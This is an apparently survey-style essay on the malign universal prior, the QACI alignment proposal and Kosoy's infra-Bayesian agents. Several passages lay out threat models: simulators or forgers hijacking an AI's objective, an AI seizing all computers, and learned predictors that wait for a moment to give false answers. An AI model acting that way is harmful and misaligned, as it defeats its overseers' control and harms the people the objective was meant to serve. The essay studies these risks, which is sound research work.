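replica: K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(pointer to the replica | …)

K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a from b, and the dots stand for the earlier parts of the same program. The laws contribute the same number of bits to both programs. The second program does not have to describe the replicas or the hidden machines, because running the laws from Adversaria's starting conditions produces them. If the other parts are also about equally long, each replica has roughly the same weight as the real planet, and the trillion replicas together have roughly a trillion times that weight.

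Building that many may be unnecessary. In the example of a universe with 2⁸⁰ planets, an ordinary planet's address took 90 bits and the address of the planet nearest the hottest object took 30. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillion replicas at ordinary addresses have a combined weight of 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁹⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰. A single replica near the hottest object has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, about a million times that of the trillion combined. Adversaria's civilisation would do better to build one replica at a place with a short address, if it could find one.

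Dai's comparison requires that civilisations like Adversaria's are not too rare. If only one civilisation in a thousand builds replicas, its programs lose 10 bits for that rarity but gain 40 from the trillion replicas.

Uneventful years need not reassure the people of Predictoria because, as Dai notes, the simulators can keep starting new replicas from the unaltered history, as they could with the AI that remembered 17 uneventful decisions. Wyeth answers that the program must also specify the moment at which the simulators intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, only about a million can have descriptions of fewer than 20 bits. Such moments become rarer as time passes, so the people of Predictoria should eventually learn that they are not in a replica of this kind. But this could take many years, and the worry would be greatest around the decisions that matter most.

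Wyeth used to think that Adversaria's program had to be longer, because it has to specify its own laws and also pick out the right planet in Predictoria. He changed his mind when he considered what it takes to specify an observer. Short addresses mostly lead to places without observers, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify a brain or a robot's sensor. It needs them because Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world it predicts, and the prior gives no extra weight to data that reach a predictor. We would take it for granted that the data come from a place with an observer, since anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. Adversaria's civilisation is interested only in decision-makers, so its program gets most of the information about where observers are without extra bits. Vanessa Kosoy traces the simulators' advantage to bridge rules and has designed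 agents that don't use such rules.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument for God. A person who thinks minds are separate from matter might find it unlikely that he is a thinking being instead of a rock. He might then conclude that another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in him, so he had better do what it wants. Wyeth had expected the universal prior to resist such reasoning, but he now thinks the prior may be more susceptible to it than we are.

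Still, Wyeth does not know whether Adversaria saves more bits on the observer than its own physics takes to specify. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve under them without anyone specifying it. Life must also evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time could be long. This requirement may be weaker than it looks, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions and a program could instead start printing when an unusual signal appears. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care about other mathematical universes, though Wyeth suspects that caring about them is a philosophical mistake. The people in Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

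The argument also remains informal. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of forum posts on the subject, was last edited in February 2026 and contains nothing later than Wyeth's post. A commenter on that post expects that as soon as anyone tries to define Adversaria precisely, it will fail at one of Wyeth's obstacles.

### Whether the simulators could know enough

The universal prior is uncomputable, so no computer in a computable universe can calculate it exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this undermines the argument (*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, 2024). If the decision-makers use the exact prior, they live in a universe that no program computes, so the simulators can't simulate it. If they use an approximation, the simulators can study them, but then someone has to show that influencing the exact prior also influences the approximation. A practical approximation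 would favour fast programs, because programs that compute irrelevant galaxies take too long to run. It would therefore give little weight to the simulators' universe.

The simulators also face a timing problem. One of the programs that the decision-makers consider computes the simulators, so a complete simulation of the decision-makers would include a slower copy of the simulators. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the program reads the simulators' output channel, the simulators will have long passed that moment and can no longer change what they wrote.

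In the comments on the post, a critic replies that the simulators don't need a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence the officials trust, and exploit them, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, a chess program can find good moves even if it treats both players' later moves as random. nostalgebraist answers that rough reasoning sometimes gets the overall result wrong, not just the details. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air around an aeroplane's wing will be badly wrong about the forces on it.

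Christiano says he has in mind systems that reason about the universal prior in the abstract, as mathematicians reason about numbers they can't calculate, and not anyone running all these programs. An AI whose objective contains the exact prior would reason about it the same way. Uncomputability doesn't protect that objective, since the AI will act on its best estimate of what the simulators would write. But uncomputability does make it less clear that the simulators could work out what to write, and it raises the question of why they would bother if nobody ever looks at the output. Christiano accepts that his argument fails if no agents treat their choices as linked to other people's reasoning about them.

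nostalgebraist later suggested a reason for them not to bother. The simulators also live in some program and would like to know which one. If civilisations like theirs tamper with the prior, they make it less reliable for themselves, so they may all do better to leave it alone. Another participant agreed that tampering might be rare, but thought this would be because everyone had learned not to trust the prior. In that case, an AI with the unmodified prior in its objective would be one of the few targets left.

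### Rival simulators and the price of simulation

Simulators with opposite goals might cancel out each other's influence on the prior. If they expected this, they might not spend any resources on it. Xu replies that a civilisation's weight halves with each extra bit needed to specify it, so the simplest one that cares about a particular decision may outweigh all its rivals. If a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave the prior to the others. They could also agree on a compromise and all push for it.

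Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, the honest program would still have almost no effect on the prediction. Suppose some simulators write 1, others write 0, and each group has a million times the weight of the honest program. The predicted probability of a 1 is then about one half, whatever Ana's camera is about to record.

The computation required is another obstacle. The universal prior does not penalise a program for running a long time, but the inhabitants have other uses for their computers. They might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves instead of searching other universes for a small chance to influence someone's beliefs there. Xu answers that the simulators can do most of the search once and use the results for many decisions, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. Christiano adds that, if few civilisations tried, each would gain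 a lot of influence, so more would join in until the simulators together controlled most of the weight.

He thinks the simulators would find it hardest to reproduce the exact history behind a particular string of data. A record from Ana's camera may depend on countless accidents, and a small error would eliminate the simulators' program. He grants that the universal prior might therefore be harmless once it has been updated on real data. But people who only reason about the prior couldn't check this, because they are no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulated history is exactly right.

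### How many mistakes the error bound allows

Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which Meulemans and colleagues restate, is the most reassuring fact about the universal prior. For a deterministic source, a short proof gives the maximum number of prediction mistakes.

Suppose the honest program is K bits long. It fits all the data, so the weight of the data is always at least 2⁻ᴷ, however long they get. That weight can't exceed the product of the probabilities the prior gave to the bits that actually came. Each time the prior gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves. This can happen at most K times, because otherwise the product would fall below 2⁻ᴷ. With a program of 20,000 bits, the prior can therefore make at most 20,000 such mistakes, even if Ana's camera runs for ever.

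The same reasoning applies from any later point. If the simulators' programs outweigh the honest program by a million to one, the honest program has a share of about 2⁻²⁰, so only about 20 more mistakes are possible.

But the theorem does not limit when the mistakes happen, and the simulators can save theirs for important decisions that people can't check or reverse. A predictor could process a lot of data before anyone relied on it, which would use up many of the possible mistakes, but nobody knows how much data is enough because K is uncomputable.

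The theorem also requires a computable source. If people act on the exact predictions of the universal prior, their world depends on something uncomputable, and the theorem no longer covers it. Saarinen (2025) notes that Solomonoff's predictor fails to converge in more circumstances than theorists thought. Hutter and Muchnik, for example, proved that it can fail on some individual data strings.

### Versions with a time limit

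The simulators' programs are short but slow, so a natural remedy is to exclude slow programs. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a predictor that considers only programs within fixed limits on length and number of steps. Its error bound is like Solomonoff's, but relative to the best program within those limits. The predictor is also computable, so in principle somebody could run it.

A critic in the same discussion points out that the limit would almost certainly exclude our own universe too, so the predictor would settle on an efficient prediction method found by brute force. That method might have a sensible prior, or it might have goals and wait for a good moment to give a false answer. The error bound allows this because it limits the total error, not its timing. If no remaining program computes our universe, an objective can't use these programs to refer to Ana, however well they predict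 her camera.

Excluding slow universes may not exclude their inhabitants' influence either. As *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains, a program can reason in general terms about what simulators would probably do without computing their universe step by step, just as a person can worry about being in a simulation without simulating the simulators. Such a program could be both short and fast.

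Limits on computation also make the choice of universal machine matter more, because, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues, computable approximations to the universal prior need not converge if they start from different machines.

Xu also considers a different remedy, choosing the universal machine at random. The objective's authors could derive it from very detailed historical records, so that simulators would have to reproduce those details to know which machine to target. Simulators who couldn't would lose the part of the anthropic update that comes from the choice of machine. But a civilisation with enough computing power might reproduce the records, and others could agree to share the influence whichever machine came up. A random machine could also be a bad one for reasons unrelated to simulators. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015)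 shows that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### An objective with the prior inside it

People who use the universal prior to predict the weather will find out tomorrow whether it was right. An objective can use the prior in a way that no observation ever tests. Suppose the authors record a long string x with Ana's camera and write:

U = Σ 2^(−length of p) · g(p) / Σ 2^(−length of p), over programs p that print x

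Here g(p) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well life goes for the woman in front of the camera in the world that p computes. U is meant to give the real world most of the weight. But if the simulators' program is 20 bits shorter than the real world's, and no other programs matter, 99.9999% of the weight goes to what happens in the simulation.

This can go wrong even if the AI makes no mistake. It could be certain that it is on Earth, with the real Ana in front of it, and still choose whatever raises U. If the simulators reward a copy of the AI for seizing all the computers by making life go well for the simulated Ana, the real AI has a reason to seize them too. More data may not help, because the simulators can reproduce the record from Ana's camera perfectly and still do as they like with everything the camera doesn't show.

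High stakes make the problem worse. Xu discusses Christiano's earlier suggestion that a desperate humanity could, as a last resort, use the universal prior to construct a utility function and let it control the entire future. Almost any civilisation that wants influence elsewhere would be interested in that decision. Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with some weight on human values if the civilisations strike a bargain.

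Some uses of the prior in an objective are more exposed than others. Christiano distinguishes an agent's own experiences, which simulators can imitate, from the things the agent considers valuable. A diamond maximiser could weight every possible world by the universal prior and choose the policy with the highest weighted total of diamonds. A few simulations of its camera would make little difference, since they contain few of the diamonds it could affect. But Christiano thinks the problem returns if the agent has to learn from data who a particular human is, and an objective about Ana requires this.

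The authors could make the AI more cautious by having it act only when the action is good for the woman in front of the camera according to every program with at least a billionth of the total weight. This would protect the real Ana as long as the honest program was no more than about 30 bits longer than the simulators' program. If it were 31 bits longer, it would fall below the threshold and the AI would ignore it. Nobody can compute the two lengths, so the authors couldn't check whether the honest program was above the threshold.

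## QACI, which finds our world by searching for a large piece of data

*Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson, 2023) is the most explicit attempt at the whole problem. It comes from Orthogonal, a research group that Tamsin Leake co-founded, and gives a formula that starts from every universe a computer could run and ends with a score for each action an AI might take. To get from the universes to the scores, the formula uses anchor data, which are long strings that the authors store in our world as landmarks and that Leake calls blobs.

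Suppose Ana's computer fills a file with a gigabyte of random bits and opens it on her screen. If she saw a message, she would work on it for a week and then save a reply. In our world she sees gibberish, so she does nothing, and some time later the authors start the AI. Its goal depends on what Ana would have replied if the file had contained a request for a good way to score actions. QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, and the interval is the week Ana would have spent on her reply.

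Christiano's 2012 objective also depends on what a hypothetical Ana would say, but it requires a record of her behaviour long enough to determine a model of her. In QACI, the random file only marks where Ana is sitting, and everything else about her comes from the physics of that world. QACI therefore deliberately searches for a program that simulates a whole universe, which was a hazard for Christiano's objective.

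In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake derives the formula step by step. She credits part of the idea to PreDCA, a proposal for an AI that looks for its user inside a model of the whole world, but she prefers to look for strings of bits because they are less abstract. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* compares QACI with the diamond maximiser. Maximising diamonds requires a definition of diamond that still works under different physics. QACI needs only some data with a causal connection to a human, although it then lets that human decide what the AI should value.

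### Every universe a quantum computer could run

In this objective, a hypothesis about physics is a starting tape for a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum program. If a quantum program can compute our universe, some tape contains that program. Leake and Persson suggest reading the tape as a binary number N and weighting it in proportion to 1/(N + 1)². Each extra bit divides the weight by about four, rather than by two as in the universal prior.

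The machine never stops, so each tape produces an endless series of world-states, which can't all have the same weight any more than infinitely many copies of Earth could. Halving the weight at every step would keep the total finite, but Leake makes the weight of step n proportional to 1/n² instead. The difference is enormous for a world that takes a long time to compute:

| Step | Cost if the weight halves at every step | Cost if the weight is 1/n² |
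|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 7 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 40 bits |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ bits | 797 bits |

If our universe needs about 10¹²⁰ steps to reach the present, halving the weight at each step would leave our world with practically none. Leake draws on an essay about computational complexity by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Leake thinks of a polynomial amount of computation as doing something, and of an exponential amount as getting the result by magic. So a world should not lose an exponential amount of weight merely because it comes late.

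This argument doesn't single out the exponent 2. One of Leake's characters asks why it isn't 1.01 or 37, and another replies that you have to pick something and that 2 is simple. The choice affects how slow universes are weighted against fast ones. At step 10¹²⁰, the penalty is about 400 bits with an exponent of 1.01 and about 14,700 bits with an exponent of 37.

UDASSA would weight each moment by the length of its description. In a forum comment, Leake considers how to weight the infinitely many copies of her in a Game of Life that grows forever, and finds inverse squares more natural than using the universal prior a second time. Inverse squares also reduce an advantage that simulators would have under UDASSA. Step 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description, so UDASSA would penalize a message left there only slightly, while inverse squares penalize it by about 660 bits. But simulators whose physics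 is quick to compute could gain from inverse squares. If they simulated only Earth and finished by step 10⁹⁰, they would have an advantage of about 200 bits over the real Earth at step 10¹²⁰.

The machine is quantum because an ordinary computer seems to need exponentially many steps to simulate quantum physics. The obvious way to simulate 300 interacting quantum bits is to track 2³⁰⁰ numbers. An ordinary machine that did this would take so many steps to reach the result that even inverse-square weighting would divide the result's weight by about 2⁶⁰⁰. A quantum machine can simulate the same 300 bits directly. If our physics uses real numbers with infinitely many digits, Leake would have the machine approximate them, using more digits at each successive step. Any finite stretch of history would eventually be simulated accurately enough that nobody living in it could tell the difference.

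### Splitting a world into the data and everything else

Leake introduces the search for the data with the Game of Life, where a world-state is just a list of the cells that are on. Suppose the anchor data are the four bits 1011, and they are in row 5, columns 10 to 13. The search uses a pair of programs:

- f takes a world-state apart. It reads the four cells and returns (1011, τ), where τ is a list of all the other cells that are on.
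- g puts a world-state together. From (1011, τ) it makes the original grid, and from (0110, τ) it makes a grid that differs only in those four cells.

Whichever of the 16 possible strings g writes, f must be able to read it back and recover the same τ. The two programs therefore find the data and define what it means to replace it. If the file were Ana's, g would produce the world in which she sees a message.

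In general, let b be the data, n their length in bits, and ω a world-state in which f finds them, so that f(ω) = (b, τ). In simplified notation, the pair's weight is:

weight(f, g) = S(f, g) · δ(ω) · average over b′ of [ P(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (running time of g and f) ]

S(f, g) measures the joint simplicity of the programs f and g, so information that both use counts only once. Simpler programs get a higher weight, and in Leake and Persson's suggested version, each extra bit divides the weight by about four. δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state ω, and it depends on when ω occurs. The average is over every n-bit string b′ that g could write in place of b. P measures how much of their past the original and altered worlds share. The length of τ doesn't matter, because otherwise each hypothesis would lose weight for the information needed to describe the rest of the universe.

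P is included because the other conditions allow absurd replacements. For example, g could scramble the whole grid whenever the new data begin with a 0, which would kill Ana, as long as f unscrambles it before returning τ. A scrambled world is very unlikely to have developed from the same earlier states as ours, so P gives this pair of f and g a low weight.

However, P can't do this in the Game of Life itself. The game is deterministic, so if the cells contain 1011 at a certain step, its history contains no otherwise identical world where they contain 0110. Leake and Persson measure a shared past by how strongly the machine reaches both states from the same start, and here it never reaches the altered one. In a quantum universe it can, because the altered world can be a real branch. If Ana's random bits come from quantum measurements, every possible file appears in some branch, including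 files that contain readable messages. This gives Leake and Persson another reason to use a quantum machine and a quantum source of random bits.

Four bits are too few for a landmark. If half of the cells are on at random and f can start reading at any of a million places, f would decode 1011 at about 62,500 of them. A random string of n bits turns up by chance about M × 2⁻ⁿ times among M decoded strings. With n = 100 and a million places, the chance of an accidental match is below 10⁻²⁴. With a gigabyte of data, M would have to be around 2 to the power of eight billion before we should expect one accidental match.

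A program can also produce a false match by supplying the data itself. For example, it could read four blank cells and flip the first, third and fourth to get 1011. This passes the test with every string, because g can flip the same cells before it writes. But the program has to contain the four bits that specify which cells to flip. If the data are random, a false match of this kind requires about as many bits as the data contain, so using a gigabyte of random bits helps prevent this too.

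### From the first file to a score for actions

The full objective uses three files that really exist:

| File | When the authors make it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early file | before the question | an explanation of QACI with its mathematics, the AI's code, Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, a language model |
| Question | after the early file | random bits |
| Late file | after the question, before the AI starts | mostly the early file again, with newer material |

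The formula then follows a chain through each candidate universe:

1. Find a world-state that contains the early file.
2. Find a later one that contains the late file.
3. Find one that contains the question, also later than the early file. The late file must come after the question.
4. Use g to replace the question with the message.
5. Look for Ana's reply in the future of the altered world.

All these searches can share information. Suppose it takes 3,000 bits to explain how to read a laptop's memory in terms of physics, and 100 more to specify a date and a range of memory. Describing the three files and the reply separately would take 12,400 bits, but sharing the explanation reduces this to 3,400. Sharing also favours hypotheses that find the question and the reply in the same way. Leake considered letting the shared information use the early and late files without counting their length,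 but rejected the idea because the programs could then print those files without finding them in any world.

The reply needs protection of its own, because the authors don't know what it contains and can't search for a particular string. Without further conditions, the easiest reply to find might be a row of zeros. So Ana's computer adds a signature, which is a long string computed from both her reply and the message:

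signed reply = H(reply, message) followed by the reply

H is a cryptographic hash, and Leake and Persson provisionally set its length at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. The signed reply must be as long as the question, so if the question is one gigabyte, the hash leaves Ana about 730 megabytes for her answer.

What she writes has to be a piece of mathematics. It receives the three files, the hypothesis about physics and the location of the question, and it returns a function u that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the final score of an action a is an average:

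Score(a) = Σ (weight of the universe and the locations) × (share of the reply) × u(a)

The shares of all the replies found for one question location add up to 1. Otherwise a universe would count for less just because Ana had worked on something complicated, which made her reply hard to find.

Ana has only a week to decide what a powerful AI should do, but her mathematics can contain another QACI question, which lets her pass her notes to another version of herself with a fresh week. As with Christiano's objective, nobody has to run the computation, so she can also ask questions that no computer could answer, such as whether a certain program ever halts. If one version of Ana is hit by a lorry, others who received similar messages can carry on. This protects against accidents that depend on what she does that week, but a power cut at the lab could affect every version.

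To make such chains more reliable, the formula passes the location of the question from one version of Ana to the next, though it must still search for each reply. If each version had to find the question again and succeeded 99% of the time, a chain of 1,000 would have about a one in 23,000 chance of finding it every time.

The AI receives Score, guesses which action has the highest value, outputs that action and halts. The action might be a command for a Linux computer, and Leake expects it to build and launch a better AI. The first AI only has to try to solve a mathematical problem whose answer depends on what Ana would have wanted. It doesn't need goals about our world, but the authors have to isolate it very carefully, since it might otherwise take over the world to get more computing power for the problem.

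### When the search finds the wrong thing by accident

Leake distinguishes two ways the search can go wrong. In a naive mislocation, it finds something irrelevant, such as a copy of the data that arose by chance. In an adversarial mislocation, it finds a copy that an agent planted to influence the AI. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the plan, raised the concern that useless results might drown out the real ones.

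Leake hopes that naive errors will mostly cancel out in the average. Suppose the real replies have 1% of the weight, and a million wrong ones share the rest equally, each scoring actions at random. For any one action, the wrong scores average 0.5, give or take about 0.0003. If Ana gives a good action 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, her 1% puts the good action ahead by 0.008, which is much larger than the random variation in the wrong scores.

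But the AI chooses among all possible actions, not just two. Among all commands of 1,000 bits, the wrong scores give the luckiest one about 0.01 more than the average command. If only a few commands are good, a lucky bad one will outscore them. The wrong scores are also unlikely to have equal weights, because simple programs have much more weight than complicated ones. A few simple mistakes could therefore dominate the average, and they would not cancel out.

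### When someone has put the data there

Leake worries more about adversarial mislocation. She expects it to come mainly from alien superintelligences and AIs on Earth, possibly including ones that QACI itself produces. Making the file longer does not prevent deliberate copies, because anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. She has three main defences against adversarial mislocation.

Her search favors the match that is closest in time. Without this rule, an AI that filled the future with forged replies could easily outweigh the real one. Weights fall with the inverse square of the step number, so all the steps after step N together have about N times the weight of step N. With the rule, the search counts a program that reads Ana's disk only at the highest-weight world-state where it works, which will usually be the earliest.

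However, the formula applies this rule separately to each pair of programs. A forger can write its reply in a format that nobody on Earth uses, such as an arrangement of asteroids. A program that reads asteroids has no earlier match on Ana's disk, so the forgery is the closest match it can find. The delay does reduce the forgery's weight. If Ana needed only a week to reply and the forgery appears 20 years after the question, it is about 1,000 times later and has about a millionth of the weight. But in Leake and Persson's suggested version, a program that is 10 bits shorter offsets this reduction.

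The forger might have trouble saving those 10 bits. Ana's reply can reuse the instructions for reading her laptop, while a program for reading asteroids needs its own instructions. An AI that takes over the lab would do better to write its forgery on the laptop.

Signatures are meant to make forgery harder. Leake and Persson require a hash that people can compute but the AI cannot, however clever it is. Computing the hash must also take longer than the correct versions of f and g could run. Otherwise a program could read some blank cells and calculate the signature without finding a reply anywhere.

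An ordinary slow hash might not be slow enough to prevent this. Ana's side has to finish computing it within the week, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second can do about 2⁷⁹ in that time. Since the formula divides a pair's weight by its running time, computing the hash gives a cheating program a penalty of at most about 79 bits, and the honest program's penalty for finding Ana's laptop could be larger. Leake and Persson suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer, which would help more because f and g are ordinary deterministic programs and the authors can deny the AI access to quantum hardware. But it wouldn't stop another AI in Ana's altered world, or an alien civilisation, from using a quantum computer to sign anything.

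The third defence requires the late file to come after the question. The AI starts only after the late file exists, so it can't improve its score by later building thousands of fake labs that contain its own questions. This is an advantage over an objective about whoever is typing now, since the AI can't manipulate a woman in its past.

But the formula does not limit the reply in this way. In the altered world, somebody could launch a dangerous AI during Ana's week, and that AI could sign replies on her behalf. Leake lists this among the problems she has not solved. The required order also does not stop simulators, who can present the early file, the question and the late file in the right sequence.

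The definition of the future that Leake and Persson sketch is also too broad. It places state B in state A's future if the machine reaches both from the same start and reaches B later. It doesn't require the path to B to go through A, so it includes later states in other branches.

This matters because the branch in which Ana's n random bits match the message has only 2⁻ⁿ of the branches' total weight. A forger in an ordinary branch can read the message, which isn't secret, and sign a reply to it. That reply could outweigh Ana's by a factor of up to 2ⁿ. A stricter definition could restart the machine from the altered world and count only what follows.

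### Whether aliens could forge any file

Quantum physics also lets distant forgers copy a file they have never seen. Suppose Ana's file is n bits long, and an alien superintelligence makes n quantum measurements, each with two equally likely results, then builds a replica of Ana's lab around whatever string comes out. In one of the resulting branches, the string matches Ana's file exactly. That branch has 2⁻ⁿ of the weight of the alien's world, which is almost zero for a gigabyte file.

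But Ana's file also came from quantum measurements, so the branch in which she has this particular file also has only 2⁻ⁿ of the weight of her world. Because the same factor applies to both hypotheses, a longer file doesn't help her. The comparison depends on the other parts of the two hypotheses, including their laws, their locations and the number of replicas.

Wikipedia might be harder to forge than random bits, because random measurements almost never produce a readable encyclopaedia. The aliens would need a good model of how planets like ours develop, and luck in getting the details right. But some of those details also depended on quantum accidents in our own history, so part of the improbability cancels out here too.

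Leake asks for someone who understands physics better than she does to work out whether aliens could forge any file in this way. She mentions the idea of replacing the early file with a function that can fetch any page of the internet and always returns the same result for a given page. Forgers would then have to prepare for any page the AI might look up. The drawback is that this would connect a very capable AI to the internet.

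The malign prior is a related danger. The objective samples from all programs when it chooses a universe and the shared information, and in every search. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* warns that this leaves a lot of room for hostile agents inside those programs.

If forgers can't be kept out, the authors could try to limit their influence on the average. Giving them a small share of the weight may not be enough. Suppose Ana's replies have 90% of the weight and a forger's have 10%. Ana gives one plan 0.80 and another 0.75, while the forger gives them 0 and 1. The averages are 0.72 and 0.775, so the forger's preferred plan wins. Leake suggests giving extreme scores less weight, or giving each scoring function a limited number of votes to distribute. She and Persson also consider replacing the average with Rose, a bargaining rule meant to reduce the power of threats. Leake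 hopes that Ana will use the time her chain of weeks gives her to find a decision theory that solves the remaining problems.

### Open problems and the plan since 2023

Leake has also left open how accurately the machine has to capture our physics. If it only approximates our universe, a small early error could lead to a history without Ana's laptop, and then no program could find the file there. The objective could require every candidate world to contain a copy of Wikipedia, as the 2023 formula in effect does. This rules out universes that merely resemble ours, but it would probably also rule out an approximation of our own, because slightly wrong physics would produce a slightly different Wikipedia and the formula accepts only exact matches.

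The AI must also be capable enough to reason about all this. In the comments on Leake's dialogue, a critic argues that the plan demands so much of the AI that it would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all. He would prefer a system that becomes useful gradually, so that people could give it only as much capability as they needed.

*The formal goal is a pointer*, an April 2024 defence of the plan, answers the objection that nobody could compute the formula. It argues that the formula's authors don't have to know human values or calculate anything, because a sufficiently capable AI will come to understand human values anyway. The formula only has to point to them strongly enough that the AI can recognise what it reduces to. If the formula points to something else, though, the AI will recognise that just as quickly and maximise that instead.

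A commenter compares this to the description theory of names. We can refer to the contents of a closed box as "the contents of the box I see in front of me" without knowing what they are. This description relies on the word "I", which a formula can't use, so QACI tries to replace it with large files of data that exist only where its authors are.

Another commenter asks whether the person at the keyboard can be trusted, and mentions Mao Zedong and the convicted financier Sam Bankman-Fried. The post's author is 60% confident that nearly everyone would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough. The commenter would not be comfortable even with an AI that maximised his own values after reflection, because gaining control of the universe may change what a person wants. He would point the AI to a social process that most people have reason to trust. QACI could in principle do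 this, since several people could share the room with Ana, but choosing better people would not help if the search finds a forger.

*the QACI alignment plan*, Leake's index of posts on the subject, was meant to track the state of the research. She later worked on the prior. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* describes an AI that keeps predicting what a long reflection by the user's past self would add to their conversation. As in QACI, the past self has more influence than the present one, which makes it harder for the AI to manipulate its user. Leake warns that this can still fail if hostile agents dominate the distributions from which the AI gets its models of the user. She therefore looks for a prior based on what somebody knows and believes, not on a list of all programs.

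Participants in the discussion of *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* raise two doubts. The user might be a poor judge of some important part of logic, and nobody knows how much damage such a mistake would do. An AI that takes many hypotheses seriously without assigning them probabilities might also never act, because at least one would always imply that any action is a bad idea.

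## Agents that model the whole world from outside and look for their makers in it

QACI needs a long random file because nothing else in its formula marks a place in our world. But an AI already has another long string, its own program. Vanessa Kosoy has designed agents that describe a whole world from outside and search it for the places where their own program runs. The agents can then look for whoever caused the program to run there.

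### What a camera adds to the laws of physics

The underlying problem, naturalised induction, is how a reasoner can learn about a world while treating its own computation as one more process in that world. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI avoid the problem by modelling the world as if from outside it. Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that this makes both systems' hypotheses much too long.

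A Cartesian agent has to predict camera pixels, which do not appear in the laws of physics, so its hypothesis needs a bridge rule as well as the laws. The rule translates quantum fields into pixel values and the agent's commands into movements of its motors. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws. If so, an agent that prefers short hypotheses judges our world mostly by the length of the bridge rule.

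Suppose somebody throws a towel over a Cartesian agent's camera. The agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that the constants of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because "all pixels black" is a short description of its input. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, because a towel covering a lens is a complicated arrangement of particles.

Because a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, it also has no use for theories about where it came from. Such theories are useful to us. Evolution explains our existence, which gives us evidence for the theory, and we can then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics.

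Kosoy and Appel argue that a long bridge rule can slow practical learners far more than it slows Solomonoff's predictor, which makes at most about a thousand extra mistakes for a thousand extra bits. A ten-digit password takes only 33 bits to write down, but an agent that has to guess it may need ten billion attempts.

They also blame bridge rules for the malign prior, since a hypothesis about simulators can use a much shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis can. In episode 14 of Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy suggests that the difference might be a hundred bits, which would multiply the weight of the simulators' hypothesis by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

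Kosoy has also told the argument as a fable. Someone wakes up without memories in a chalk circle, and seven wizards explain that they have summoned a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The newcomer soon understands the laws of that world, but keeps wondering why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea, which the laws do not explain. The hypothesis that simulators are running the world does explain it, because they would choose the point of view of the one being on whom everything depends. A milkmaid would find this hypothesis much less convincing.

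Kosoy thinks this scenario does not depend on the peculiarities of the universal prior. The newcomer needs only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about its own experience, and enough intelligence to work out what simulators would want. Kosoy therefore expects that limiting running time would not help. Any powerful agent must prefer simple explanations, so Kosoy would change the hypotheses instead. One critic could not imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy replied that nobody has yet developed the subject, and asked him to imagine that it explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else did.

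### Hypotheses about physics and about programs

Unlike AIXI, Kosoy and Appel's agents use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones, and their hypotheses cover the outputs of programs as well as the state of the world.

The sets are for things that an agent cannot model. Suppose an agent receives one bit a day. On even days the bits follow a pattern, and on odd days they follow no rule the agent has considered. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat the odd days as fair coin tosses. If only a third of those bits are ones, this error can prevent it from learning the pattern on the even days too. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even days and allow every distribution on the odd ones. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for not knowing which probabilities to use.

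The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. If a bet pays $10 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent values it at $3 and would rather have $4 for certain. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least as much as it calculated. An agent inside the world needs this kind of guarantee because it is smaller than the world and cannot have a complete description of it.

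The other change is that each hypothesis has two parts, a physical world and a table that lists what every program outputs. The agent is uncertain about both. It is uncertain about the table because it does not know what a long program will output until it has run it. The two parts are usually connected. For example, when a computer runs a program, the number on its screen is the one the table lists for that program.

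Kosoy and Appel use this connection to test whether a world runs a program. The world runs the program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different.

The agent applies this test to itself. Its program takes everything it has seen and done so far as input and returns its next action. If a hypothetical world runs that program with a red room as its input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

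### A world with two programs

Kosoy uses an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. R is the agent's program with the red room as input, and G is the same program with the green room as input. Each outputs 0 to raise the left hand or 1 to raise the right. The possible output tables are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with R's output first.

Here are four hypotheses about a very small physical world that contains one or two mechanical arms:

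| Hypothesis | What the physical world is like | Programs it must run | What the agent should expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one arm, in the position R outputs | R | red |
| B | one arm, in the position G outputs | G | green |
| C | two arms, one for each program | R and G | red in one place, green in another |
| D | one arm, always on the left | neither | nothing, because it need not exist there |

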